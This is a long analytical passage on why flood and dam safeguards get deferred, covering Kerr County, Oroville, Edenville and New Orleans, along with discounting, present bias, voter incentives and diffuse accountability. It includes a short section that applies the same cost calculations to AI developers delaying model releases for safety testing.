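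### Kerr County: a warning system built once and lost

In 1988, a year after a flood on the Guadalupe killed ten teenagers who were leaving a camp by bus, Kerr County's river authority raised taxes by 50% to build a flood warning system. The Texas Tribune's *Plans for flood warning system floundered before Hill Country floods* (2025) reports that the system later fell into disrepair. Satija and Grunau report that by July 2025 there was no working river gauge anywhere near Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp upstream. The $976,000 proposal of 2017 would have restored a system that local taxpayers had once paid for and officials had allowed to lapse.

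The county asked for a federal grant of $731,413, which would have left about $245,000 to raise locally. Texas's emergency management agency, which distributes the federal money, refused the first application because the county had no current plan for reducing its disaster risks. It refused a later application because counties damaged by Hurricane Harvey had priority.

In 2024 the river authority asked the state for the full $1 million. In its application, which ABC News (2025) obtained, the authority warned of "high walls of fast moving water". The state's offer was mostly a loan. The Texas Tribune found that the largest grants went to places with the lowest household incomes, which put Kerr at a disadvantage regardless of its flood risk. A former state employee who had helped start the fund said the exact amounts had no specific logic behind them.

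The authority turned down the offer and worked instead on a dashboard that collected existing data for emergency crews. At a hearing in July 2025, legislators pointed out that the authority had a reserve of $3.4 million. Its general manager replied that state reviewers had told the authority to use some of the surplus for its current budget. The reserve was more than three times the price of the system, so the authority chose to put other priorities first, even if the state's offer was poor.

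The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) makes it less certain that the system would have saved most of the victims. The flood killed 117 people in the county and left two missing. Of these, 28 were at Camp Mystic. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., but the camp's director did not start moving children until about 3:00. Over roughly the next two hours, the river at nearby Hunt rose from about 10 feet to 37.5. The camp had no written evacuation plan, only written instructions to stay in the cabins and wait during a flood, and nobody used its loudspeakers to tell the children to leave.

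The county's officials also missed the warning. The county judge, its chief elected official, was away and unaware of the flood. The emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, and no deputy was on watch. The county's emergency plan rated flash flooding "highly likely" and suggested notifying the public and evacuating low ground after such a warning. The proposed warning system included sensors but no sirens, so it would have sent its readings to officials who were not there to act on them. Working sirens might have woken the camp, but its staff had no training in what to do next. An evacuation drill and a deputy on duty would have cost very little, so a shortage of grant money cannot explain why they were missing.

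The committees' four conclusions all concern the camp, not the funding of the warning system. Nogueras Ramos reported in *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (2026) that lawmakers said they had already fixed all but one of the deficiencies investigators found. Lawmakers had required sirens in flood-prone areas hit by the disaster and approved $50 million for them. But two bills to set standards for emergency coordinators failed, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so a Texas county can still appoint a coordinator with no formal training.

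### The causes compared

| Missing safeguard | Who knew of the weakness | Cost of the fix | Who would have paid | Why it did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chute and protected hillside, Oroville | Geologists in the 1960s knew of the weak rock; later inspectors saw cracks and thought them harmless | Nobody had priced one | The Department, with money from water agencies | Reviewers did not go back to the original records |
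| Larger spillway, Edenville | Engineers from 1978, then owners and regulators | $5–10 million | The owner | Power sales could not cover it, and others who benefited did not contribute |
| Stronger bank, Edenville | Nobody, though drillings showed loose sand | Within the owner's means | The owner | Engineers checked only two cross-sections |
| Flood warning system, Kerr County | County, city, river authority and state | About $1 million | Federal or state government, with a local share | Failed grant applications, and local bodies that would not pay the rest |

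Lack of money was the main cause at the Edenville spillway and a partial cause in Kerr County. At Oroville and in the Edenville embankment, as in New Orleans, the missing step was a cheap investigation. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because France and Irfan Alvi, an engineer who specializes in human error, served on both dam investigation teams. Investigators who have found neglected records at one dam will probably look for them at the next.

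### Organizations that were lucky

All of these inquiries began because something had failed, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous deferral is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 12 of 1,000 dams fail and investigators find overdue repairs at 9 of the 12. If 600 of the 1,000 had overdue repairs, 1.5% of those dams failed (9 of 600), compared with 0.75% of the rest (3 of 400), so dams with overdue repairs failed at twice the rate. If 750 had overdue repairs, the failure rate was 1.2% in both groups. The accident reports would be the same in either case because they cover only the 12 dams that failed.

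The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that at least 90 local governments in Texas had turned down money from the same state fund in five years. The city of Robinson, for example, wanted $2.4 million to buy and demolish houses in the path of floods. The state offered $236,000, on condition that the city carry out a study costing more than half of that. Kerr's refusal became notorious because of the flood that followed. The others may have judged their risks better, or may not have had such a flood yet.

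The Oroville findings on management have a similar problem. The Independent Forensic Team criticized the Department for being overconfident, reacting to problems instead of preventing them, and relying too much on its regulators, but each time added that this was "not atypical" of large dam owners. If most owners behave this way and most dams don't fail, these habits alone cannot explain why Oroville did.

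The team's comparison of the chute with 110 others from the same period is more useful. Only about 8% of the others had drains that stuck up into the slab, and none of those drains took up as much of the slab's thickness as Oroville's did. That suggests Oroville's design was unusual, although the team compared only the chutes' designs, not how well they had lasted.

### Warnings that look clearer afterwards

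People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The Oroville team called the chute's failure "inevitable", but the cracked chute had carried water for nearly fifty years, and successive outside consultants had looked at it without alarm. France and colleagues called the Edenville collapse "foreseeable and preventable", but acknowledged that engineers of water-storage dams had not usually considered static liquefaction.

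A fairer test is whether an ordinary procedure of the time would have revealed the problem. At Edenville, a standard stability calculation would have shown that the slope was too steep, even if the engineer had never heard of liquefaction. The Oroville hillside also meets this test, since anyone who checked the 2005 memo against its attachments could have seen the error. The cracks in the chute meet it less clearly, because they were alarming only to someone who connected them with the drains, the leakage and the weak rock.

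Documents written before a disaster are more reliable evidence than memories collected after it, because people who know that a dam has failed may remember having had more doubts than they did. Woolley and Shabman relied on dated papers for New Orleans, whereas the Oroville team based its findings about the Department's management mostly on interviews and surveys. The Kerr County commissioners' discussions are on the record from 2016 onward, so their concern about floods was not hindsight.

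Officials who sleep through a warning are easier to excuse if they receive many false alarms. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees report that only two flash flood warnings applied to Camp Mystic during summer camp seasons between October 2007 and July 2025. The warning at 1:14 a.m. was therefore rare, and its meaning was clear before anyone knew the outcome. The count excludes flood watches, which are broader and less urgent.

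Comparing failed dams with dams that did not fail would best correct both biases. Researchers could match each failed dam with several survivors of similar age, height and construction, collect their inspection and repair records up to the same date, and remove any sign of which dams later failed. Engineers would then pick the dams they thought were in danger. If they picked as many survivors as failures, the warnings that looked plain in the inquiries were of little use for prediction. The records should include near misses, which are hard to find for spillways because spillway accidents seldom kill anyone and often go unreported. For the Texas fund, researchers could follow the places that refused money and the 140 projects that received it, and compare their losses in floods of similar size.

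Some of the necessary records are starting to exist. After Oroville, a panel for FERC (2018) examined how well the agency's inspections and five-year reviews had worked there. Since April 2022, FERC's rules have required comprehensive reviews of the dams it regulates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. But France and colleagues note that states regulate more than 90% of American dams. Most states still rely heavily on physical inspections, which were not enough to reveal the danger at Oroville.

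## Does discounting the future explain why prevention is put off?

Edenville Dam stood for 42 years after engineers first reported that its spillways were too small, and nobody enlarged them. Ordinary discounting, the tendency to give less weight to distant events, is too weak to explain such long delays by itself. It encourages delay because the repair bill is due now and the flood may be decades away, but it matters mostly when whoever pays for a safeguard would bear only a small part of the loss.

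### What discounting does to a levee upgrade

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a person or organization marks down future money to compare it with money today. At 7%, $107 next year is worth $100 now, because $100 invested at 7% would grow to $107. The present value (PV) of a benefit B that arrives in t years, at a rate r, is:

PV = B ÷ (1 + r)^t

If the benefit arrives every year for n years, these terms add up to:

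PV = B × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^n] ÷ r

Suppose a levee upgrade costs $100 million and, for 50 years, removes a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion flood. It lowers the expected annual loss by $100 million. The last column of the table shows the present value of that benefit over those 50 years.

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 due in 3 years | Value today of $100 due in 50 years | Value today of $100 million a year for 50 years |
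|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $91.50 | $22.80 | $2.6 billion |
| 7% | $81.60 | $3.40 | $1.4 billion |
| 20% | $57.90 | 1 cent | $0.5 billion |

US agencies have long used discount rates of 3% and 7%, while 20% is closer to the return investors want from a risky business. A 20% rate nearly wipes out the benefit in the fiftieth year, but the flood is just as likely in the first year, so much of the benefit comes early. The upgrade is still worth five times its cost at that rate, and it would remain worthwhile until the rate reached about 100% a year.

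The discount rate can decide whether a real project looks worthwhile. At Edenville, the crude estimate of the expected annual loss was at least $1 million, and a larger spillway would have cost $5–10 million. Preventing a $1 million annual loss for 50 years is worth about $26 million today at a discount rate of 3% and $14 million at 7%, but only $5 million at 20%. A company that demanded a 20% return could therefore have rejected the spillway even if it had expected to pay for all the damage itself.

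### A sponsor that pays 30% and loses 2%

Now suppose a local sponsor must pay 30% of the cost of the levee upgrade, as in New Orleans, but would bear only 2% of the flood loss. Homeowners, insurers and federal taxpayers would bear most of the rest, and the law often limits what a flood agency has to pay.

The sponsor would pay $30 million for a benefit of $2 million a year. At 7%, that benefit has a present value of about $27.6 million, so the sponsor would lose by building. Each year of delay saves it $2.1 million, the return on the $30 million it keeps, and costs it $2 million in expected damage. The comparison is the same every year, so the sponsor defers indefinitely. For the public, a year's delay saves $7 million in interest and costs $100 million in expected damage. Over 50 years of waiting, the chance of at least one such flood is about 39%.

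The discount rate does affect this sponsor's decision. At 3%, the sponsor's benefit would be worth $51.5 million and it would build at once. But the decision is close only because the sponsor's share of the loss is so small. If it bore 30% of the loss as well as 30% of the cost, its benefit at 7% would be worth about $414 million, and it would build at any plausible discount rate.

Kerr County's river authority turned down state money that was almost all an interest-free loan, which makes its decision a rough test of whether discounting explains delay. Such a loan is most attractive to a borrower that discounts heavily, because it can spend now and repay in money that it values less. For example, repaying the $950,000 in equal parts over 20 years would have had a present value of about $500,000 at a 7% discount rate. The refusal is therefore hard to explain by a high discount rate. It is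 easier to explain if the authority expected much of the benefit to go to other people, though some public bodies also simply dislike debt.

### Present bias

An organization that discounts the future at a constant rate sticks to its plans unless the facts change. If it decides today that building next year is best, it will still think so next year. Many people instead apply an extra discount to everything that isn't immediate, which economists call present bias.

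Suppose that the sponsor uses a discount rate of 3%, at which it ought to build, but also marks down everything after this year by another 10%. The upgrade's benefit is now worth about $46 million to it, well above the $30 million cost, so the sponsor still wants the upgrade. It then compares building now with building next year:

- Postponing the bill makes it feel like $26.2 million instead of $30 million, a saving of $3.8 million.
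- Postponing the protection costs about $1.8 million.

The sponsor decides to wait a year. It sincerely plans to wait only that long, because the extra 10% markdown applies equally to next year and the year after and so gives no reason to prefer the later date. But when next year comes, the bill is immediate again and the sponsor makes the same choice. It can keep delaying for decades without ever deciding against the upgrade. An owner who bore the whole cost and the whole loss would need an extra markdown of more than 40% to do the same.

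The Kerr County commissioners' years of talk about flood warnings could reflect either present bias or repeated failure to win grants for a system the county wanted. Present bias about money fits poorly with New Orleans and Oroville, where the missing step was a cheap investigation. Present bias fits those cases better if it includes avoiding the other immediate burdens of an investigation, such as staff time and the trouble that bad news would cause.

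### Voters who reward relief but not preparedness

Elected officials may neglect prevention even if they care about the future, because voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county data from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party in each county with federal disaster spending in the three years before the election, counting relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood-control works. They adjusted for each county's usual political leanings and for national swings.

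When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra calculated separately, from the effect of a 1% rise in relief nationwide, that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The federal budget also favored relief, with an average of $3.05 billion a year spent on it between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness. For each dollar of relief, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents before the 1988 election to 1 cent before the 2004 election, or 5 cents counting firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

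Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. They reached that figure in three steps:

1. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over the previous two cycles cost $6.7 million.
2. It reduced damage in the current cycle by about 0.105%.
3. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million, about seven times the cost.

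Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 when they also count later years, assuming a 4% interest rate and some wear on the works. The single-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over past projects, and they acknowledge that a government that pays for its most urgent projects first will get less from additional spending.

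Such quick returns make impatience an unlikely explanation. A voter would need a discount rate of about 65% a year to value $7.37 in four years at only $1 today. Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters had short memories, because relief spending in the last year before an election won about as many votes as relief spending over the whole three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was not simply that a later president got the credit. These tests make it harder to blame the timing of the spending, though they do not directly measure how much voters value the future.

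Who received the money mattered more. Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when a whole community shared the benefit, as with clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending was shared in this way, and the 0.4% that went to individuals was too little for Healy and Malhotra to tell whether voters would reward it.

Ignorance may also lead people to put off prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that traced opposition to a lack of information, or to misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness over relief, rather than to a lack of personal experience with disasters. This is plausible because nobody sees the damage that a levee prevents.

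A catastrophe can change voters' priorities, at least for a while. In 2006, the year after Katrina, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. In a poll late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls used different questions, so the real drop was probably smaller.

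### The repair backlog

Owners and governments have not paid for many of the repairs that American dams need. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), whose members regulate most American dams, estimates that rehabilitating the country's non-federal dams would cost $209.6 billion, including $48 billion for the most critical ones. ASDSO's *$209.6 Billion Needed to Rehabilitate Nation's Non-Federal Dams* bases this estimate on the costs of more than 500 projects.

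The estimate rose from $34 billion in 2003 to $165.2 billion in March 2025, according to ASDSO's *The Cost of Rehabilitating Our Nation's Dams* (2025). But this growth is a poor measure of how much repair work owners have put off. ENR's *Costs Soaring for Upgrades of Non-Federal Dams* (2023) reported a jump from $75.7 billion to $157.5 billion in a single year, which is faster than dams deteriorate. ASDSO attributes the rise partly to higher labor and material costs and partly to broader engineering studies, but it also says that inspectors are finding defects faster than owners fix them.

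Rising prices weaken the financial case for waiting. A dam owner who delays saves interest on the cost of the work, but if that cost rises by 7% a year, an owner with a 7% discount rate saves nothing and bears the risk for another year.

The figures for levees are vaguer. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) estimated in 2021 that repairs would cost $70 billion, and its 2025 report card put the cost significantly higher, according to a summary by FISHBIO, a fisheries consultancy. Nearly two-thirds of the levees in the national database have had no assessment of the risk to the people behind them, so nobody can yet say whether upgrading those levees would be worth the cost.

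The federal government has also taken back money it had set aside for dams. According to ASDSO, a 2021 law made more than $4 billion available for dam rehabilitation, about 2% of the current backlog, but the government later withdrew or diverted a significant part of it. ASCE (2025) reported that Congress had by then redirected $364 million of roughly $3 billion for dam safety. In ASCE (2026), Brian Graber of American Rivers, a group that promotes dam removal, said that dam failures and emergency interventions rose from three a year in 1994–2003 to 76 a year in 2014–2023. Better reporting probably accounts for some of that rise, because a 25-fold increase is so large.

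A backlog shows what each project would cost, but not whether it is worth funding. Bringing a remote dam up to the current design standard may cost far more than any damage its failure would cause. The engineers and regulators who publish these totals also want governments to spend more. The $48 billion for the most critical dams is therefore better evidence of underfunding than the full $209.6 billion.

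### What a dollar of prevention saves

The best-known figures on the benefits come from *Mitigation Saves*, a study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, which Congress chartered. *Mitigation Saves* examined 23 years of federal grants for reducing damage from floods, wind, earthquakes and fire. The grants cost $27.4 billion and brought benefits of $157.9 billion, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Calculations of this kind already discount future benefits, so if the ratio is even roughly right, ordinary discounting cannot explain why governments do not spend more.

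The ratio may be a poor guide to other projects. The research organization RAND notes that the law requires FEMA to fund only projects that pass its benefit-cost test. The average for those projects will therefore look good, regardless of the value of the projects FEMA rejected. NIBS found a ratio of 7 to 1 for river floods, but that figure comes from buying or demolishing buildings in flood-prone places, so it is weak evidence about the value of levees or dams.

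Some of the numbers also rest on little data. For a 2018 volume of NIBS's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, researchers reviewed 859 grants from one federal agency to study roads and utilities. Only 16 were relevant, and only 12 had enough data to calculate a ratio. The funders also had an interest in the results. According to NIBS's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), they included FEMA, the council that writes model building codes, and the insurance industry's institute for business and home safety.

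The ratio also depends on how one values lives. Deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress account for 43% of the benefits. Without them the ratio falls to about 3.3 to 1, which is still well above break-even. These criticisms rule out applying the 6 to 1 ratio to a particular levee, but they do not suggest that the average federal project was a waste of money.

NIBS also estimated that society saves $4 for every dollar spent on making buildings stronger than certain parts of the building code require. ENR reported that the developer pays the extra cost, while tenants get the largest benefits. So even a developer who did not discount the future at all would have little reason to spend the money.

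### How much would discounting reduce harm from AI?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect the worst harms within years, not decades. The Redwood essay, for example, gives a high yearly estimate of the risk of an AI takeover. If a loss of $10 billion is three years away, a 7% discount rate reduces its present value to $8.2 billion, and a 20% rate to $5.8 billion. These adjustments are small compared with the disagreement over the probability of the loss, where estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

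Discounting has more effect on harm that arrives soon and then lasts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most of the lives lost to extinction would be those of people not yet born, so the size of that loss depends heavily on the discount rate. For a permanent loss of $1 a year, the present value is about $33 at 3% and $14 at 7%. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is a large loss at any discount rate.

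Present bias is harder to rule out. It leads people to discount a harm expected next year by the same extra percentage as one expected in fifty years, and a developer that releases models often has many chances to put off a safeguard until the next version. But for a company whose sales are growing as fast as Anthropic's, the immediate cost of delaying a release probably matters more.

### The price of a week's delay

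*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (Caijing, 2026) gives the exact figure as $16.956 billion. That is about $1.3 billion a week. The research group Epoch AI (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue in August above $40 billion, which is nearly $800 million a week.

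Holding a new model back for a week of testing would cost the company less than $1.3 billion, because its existing models keep selling in the meantime. It would lose the full amount only if it sold nothing that week. In June 2026 Anthropic offered its much-publicized Claude Mythos model only to members of a consortium, R&D World reported, yet its revenue for that quarter grew by about 144%. Sales clearly did not depend on a wider release, though one might have made them grow even faster.

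The following quarter is a harsher test because Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue still grew by about 47%, but this was much slower than before. Falling behind may well have cost Anthropic a good deal, though nobody can say how much of the slowdown came from weaker models.

The growth rate gives a better estimate of what a week's delay would cost. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 3% a week. If all of that growth depended on a new model, and a week's delay pushed it back by a week, sales would have been about 3% lower throughout the quarter, a loss of roughly $500 million. That is less than half of the simple figure, even though it assumes that older models would have brought in no growth.

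A shortage of computing power further lowers the cost of delaying a new model. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A developer short of machines can use those intended for the new model to run its older models or to start training the next one earlier, so it doesn't have to pay for idle machines. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, or more than $700 million a week.

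A developer that has already signed contracts for its machines must pay for them whether or not it makes a sale, so in the short run a lost sale costs it most of the price. The company's adjusted operating profit, about $190 million a week at a 15% margin, therefore understates what it would lose in the short run from missed sales.

Losing a customer for good would cost more than these figures suggest. Caijing reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. When a customer switches to a rival during the delay, the developer also loses that future growth. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

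The levee calculation can also be applied to an AI developer deciding whether to wait a week for extra testing, with the $500 million estimate as the cost of waiting and the same $10 billion loss. A developer that counted the whole loss as its own should wait if the testing would lower the chance of the loss by more than 5 percentage points. If the loss is three years away, discounting at 7% raises that threshold to 6.1 points, and discounting at 20% raises it to 8.6. A developer that would bear only 2% of the loss has at most $200 million at stake, so on these figures it would not wait even if the loss were certain without the testing. A real company would also lose customers after a disaster, and their business could easily be worth more than $500 million.

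## Who answers for a safeguard when several bodies share the decision?

Most of the water that filled central New Orleans in 2005 came through three breaches in the walls of two drainage canals, even though the water in the canals never reached the tops of those walls. The Corps's district and regional offices, two local agencies and Congress had all made decisions about the walls. This was diffuse accountability, in which several people or bodies each hold part of a safety decision and none answers for the whole. None of the bodies involved in New Orleans had worked out that the walls were too weak, so none rejected a stronger design knowing that the city needed it.

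### Gates or walls

New Orleans pumps its rainwater into Lake Pontchartrain through three canals, each two and a half to three miles long. The pumps are at the inland ends, so the canals are open to the lake, and a hurricane can push lake water up them into the city. The 1962 plan added no protection along the canals, because gates at the entrances to the lake would have kept the surge well below the existing banks. After Hurricane Betsy, the Corps redid its wave calculations and found the banks too low and too unstable. When it dropped the plan for lake gates, the canals needed still more protection.

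The Corps could close the canal mouths with gates during a storm or raise the banks on both sides with walls. Gates would keep the surge out of the city, while walls would let it into the canals and contain it there, exposing nearly 11 more miles of defenses to the water. The Corps preferred gates and designed a new type, each hung on an off-center vertical pin. A surge from the lake would swing the gate shut, and water pumped from the city would push it open again once the lake had fallen.

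The Corps's local partner, the Orleans Levee District, objected to the gates, and so did the Sewerage and Water Board, which ran the pumps. Hurricanes bring rain, and the pumps could not drain the city while the gates were closed. Levee district engineers who watched a model operate also thought that floating debris might jam the gates. The Corps replied that a high lake would greatly reduce the pumps' capacity anyway, so closing the gates would cause little extra flooding.

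### Why the local agencies wanted the expensive plan

Washington paid 70% of the cost of hurricane protection, but drainage was entirely a local expense. If the local partner wanted something dearer than the cheapest reliable plan, the Corps treated the difference as a "betterment", which the local partner had to pay for in full. Woolley and Shabman give the costs for the London Avenue and Orleans Avenue canals, from which the shares follow:

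| Plan for the two canals | Total ($ million) | Federal share | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 24.2 | 16.9 | 7.3 |
| Walls, with the extra cost as a betterment | 87.6 | 16.9 | 70.7 |
| Walls, with 70% federal money | 87.6 | 61.3 | 26.3 |

Gates appear to have been the cheapest option for the local agencies, but they did nothing for drainage. Extra pumps at the mouths of the three canals would have cost more than $100 million, all paid locally. The agencies were also planning to raise the banks of at least one canal at their own expense to let it carry more rainwater. If the walls became part of the federal project, that work could count toward their 30% share.

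In October 1990 the levee district's board authorized its president to hire a consultant to "inform" Congress. According to the minutes, members thought the fee was small compared with the possible gain. Later that month, a congressional conference committee told the Corps in its report to "favorably consider" walls, but didn't say who would pay. In the appropriations act for 1992, Congress ordered walls on both canals and set the federal share at 70%. Successive administrations left the work out of their budgets because they thought it broke their rule of funding only the cheapest plan, so Congress added the money each year.

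Walls may well have been the cheaper plan overall for a city that needed both drainage and flood protection, so it would be unfair to describe the choice of walls as just a way to get federal money. In 1984 the Corps estimated that gates with extra pumps at all three canals would cost $124 million, and by 1990 it estimated that walls would cost $107 million. But in 1984 it had expected walls to cost $200–250 million, and part of the later saving came from building them on shallower foundations.

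### The load test

Most of the canal walls were I-walls, which builders make by driving interlocking steel sheets through an earth bank into the ground and capping them with concrete. An I-wall fits on a narrow strip of land, which mattered because houses stood close to the canals. It also costs about a third as much as a T-wall, which rests on additional piles. Much of an I-wall's cost depends on how deep the steel goes.

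The Corps's existing rules were based on water pressing on a wall for weeks, as in a river flood. A hurricane surge usually lasts less than a day, and clay resists a short load better than a long one. With more than $100 million of I-walls to build in the region, the Corps decided to find out whether the rules were too cautious. In 1985 it built a 200-foot trial wall near Morgan City, Louisiana, in soft clay that it considered close to the worst in the area. The rules required steel 44 feet deep to hold back eight feet of water. The engineers drove it 23 feet, pooled water against the wall and measured how far it leaned.

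They concluded that steel deeper than about 28 feet would hardly reduce the leaning. The regional division issued draft rules based on the test in December 1987 and final ones in July 1989. For hurricane walls in soft clay that faced no significant waves, designers now had to check only the short load. The effect was large at the two places where the London Avenue walls later broke:

| Depth of the steel's lower end (feet below the reference level) | Levee district's design, 1986 | Levee district's interim design, 1990 | Corps's final design, 1993 |
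|---|---|---|---|
| North breach | 31 | 24 | 16 |
| South breach | 46 | 27 | 16 |

The levee district's engineers meant the 1990 design only as a stopgap against a 1-in-100-year surge, but it called for deeper steel than the Corps's final design, which was for a 1-in-300-year surge. Woolley and Shabman presume that the stopgap design did not use the new rules.

In 2005 the canal walls failed in a way the designers had not considered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*, the rising water tilted the walls and opened a small gap at their base, then poured in and in effect cut the bank in half. The trial wall had also leaned and opened a gap. *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee Board* (Rogers, Kemp and colleagues, 2015) says the engineers missed that gap because they had covered it with a tarpaulin, for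 safety and to stop leaks.

The test also did not account for water seeping under a bank, which is one reason to drive steel deep. Blocking it matters most in sand, and in 1977 the Corps's own soil studies found a buried beach close to the bottoms of the canals, with a risk of "excessive and dangerous" water pressure. Seepage beneath the steel caused at least one of the London Avenue breaches.

Outside experts might have noticed either problem, but the Corps laboratory's board of geotechnical consultants had been abolished in 1978 to save money. Rogers and colleagues say the shorter steel saved about $100 million. That estimate is probably too high, since Woolley and Shabman attribute about the same saving to all the cost-cutting on the canals combined.

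### Nobody assessed the two decisions together

Choosing walls over gates made the line of defense longer, which created more places where a weak spot could let the water in. A wide safety margin in the foundations would have compensated for this, but the new rules reduced that margin. Woolley and Shabman found no evidence that anyone in the Corps had fully evaluated the two changes together.

Two design choices that each seem acceptable can together create a much larger risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each mile of wall on deep foundations has a 0.1% chance of failing in the design storm, independently of the others. Eleven miles then have about a 1.1% chance of at least one breach, which an engineer comparing walls with gates might accept. If shallower foundations raise the chance to 1% a mile, an engineer looking at one short stretch might accept that too, but the chance of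 at least one breach along the 11 miles is then about 10.5%.

The decisions also influenced each other. Rogers and colleagues say that the new foundation rules helped bring the cost of walls on the third canal, at 17th Street, close to that of gates. By 1990 the Corps estimated that the walls would cost $20.7 million and the gates $20.5 million, and it recommended walls because the local agencies wanted them. The cheaper foundations therefore made it easier to choose walls, the plan that depended most on good foundations.

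Nothing in the documents suggests that the engineers thought they were trading safety for money. The draft rules describe the deeper steel as excess that improved neither the wall nor the bank. The canal walls are therefore a different kind of failure from the low levees elsewhere in the city. The District knew in general terms that those levees fell short, but the people involved in the canal walls did not know that they had removed a safeguard.

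The number of agencies explains only part of this ignorance, because the same two Corps offices handled both decisions. In January 1988 their staff met and named the three canals as places to use the new rules, because of the "high potential for savings". But the questions were split between separate studies. The canal studies compared the costs of two plans and assumed that both were reliable, while the load test measured how one wall behaved in one kind of soil. Neither required an estimate of the chance that the whole ring around the city would hold. Formal methods for such estimates were rare outside nuclear power at the time, but Woolley and Shabman do not accept this as a full excuse, since the engineers would have been familiar with the idea of reliability.

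Other warnings went to people with narrower responsibilities. In the early 1980s an engineering firm warned the water board that dredging the 17th Street Canal might let pressure build up in the sand below. The Corps raised a similar concern before it granted a dredging permit. The board's engineers ran a trial that satisfied the Corps, and dredging went ahead. In 1993 a construction company told the Corps that the ground under the new walls there was too weak to build on. This warning became a contract dispute, where the main question is who should pay for the extra work.

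### The harsher reading, and a retraction

Investigators funded by the National Science Foundation judged the builders more severely. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Findings and Recommendations* (2006) describes a "persistent pattern" of cutting costs in ways that compromised safety. The team estimated that the system's design allowed risks 100 to 1,000 times higher than American engineers usually accept for dams upstream of similar populations. It also found no "centralized and focused responsibility" for protecting the city. The team's *Organized for Failure* (2006), which drew on more than 2,800 documents and 220 interviews, traced the disaster to breakdowns within and between the many organizations involved.

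The strongest support for this view comes from places where one agency's property met another's. Floodwater broke through at two points where a railroad crossed the levees beside a shipping canal, and both points had failed in Hurricane Betsy forty years earlier. On the Orleans Avenue Canal, a stretch of wall beside an old pumping station was missing, which left a gap five or six feet lower than the walls on either side. To close the gap, the levee district, the water board, the state transport department and possibly the federal highway agency would have had to agree on a plan, and by 2005 they had not. Water ran through the gap into the city. This also lowered the water level in the canal, which is one reason the walls there survived.

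The team blamed the two local agencies for the lack of gates at the canal mouths. It called gates "the superior technical solution" and said that "dysfunctional interaction" between the agencies had prevented the Corps from building them. Two of the team's three leaders, Rogers and Seed, later withdrew this charge. They and two co-authors read minutes of the levee district's engineering committee that the team had not had in 2006. They found that the levee district and the water board had agreed about the gates, that Corps staff had attended nearly all the meetings, and that the Corps had presented the two plans as equally effective. According to *Study Corps decisions not Orleans Levee Board doomed canal walls in Katrina* (2018), Rogers said the team had been wrongly told that the agencies' relationship was dysfunctional.

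One co-author, Bosworth, was a researcher for Levees.org, a campaign group on levee safety, so the paper is not a neutral audit. But the Corps's own 1990 design paper supports its main point. It recommended walls for the 17th Street Canal, where one of the three breaches occurred, so the local agencies cannot have forced walls on the Corps there. Gates without extra pumps might also have let rain flood the city. After Katrina, the Corps installed gates with large pumps beside them.

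The levee district still had some influence over the outcome, since it lobbied for walls on the canal where the other two breaches occurred. It relied on the Corps to make those walls strong enough, but the Corps had set out to make them cheaper. Harrison and Tucker (2006), in *Local Sponsor Considerations & Roles in Decision Making*, found that the Corps generally consulted its local partners after it had made a decision, and then mainly about money, which would tell them much about their share of the cost but little about the foundations.

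### A builder that nobody can sue

Courts can act as a check when no agency is clearly in charge, because a party that might have to pay damages has a reason to find out whether its work is sound. The Corps did not face that risk. When Congress committed the federal government to large flood works on the Mississippi in 1928, it also ruled out federal liability "of any kind" for flood damage. In January 2008, Judge Stanwood Duval applied that law to the failed canal walls and dismissed the residents' claims, though he sharply criticized the Corps's work.

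Residents initially won a second case, about a shipping channel east of the city. They argued that the Corps had let the channel erode and destroy wetlands that used to weaken storm surges. Because the channel was built for navigation, Duval held that the 1928 law did not cover it, and in November 2009 he found the Corps liable. An appeals court agreed in March 2012 but reversed itself six months later, relying on another rule that protects federal agencies from lawsuits over discretionary decisions.

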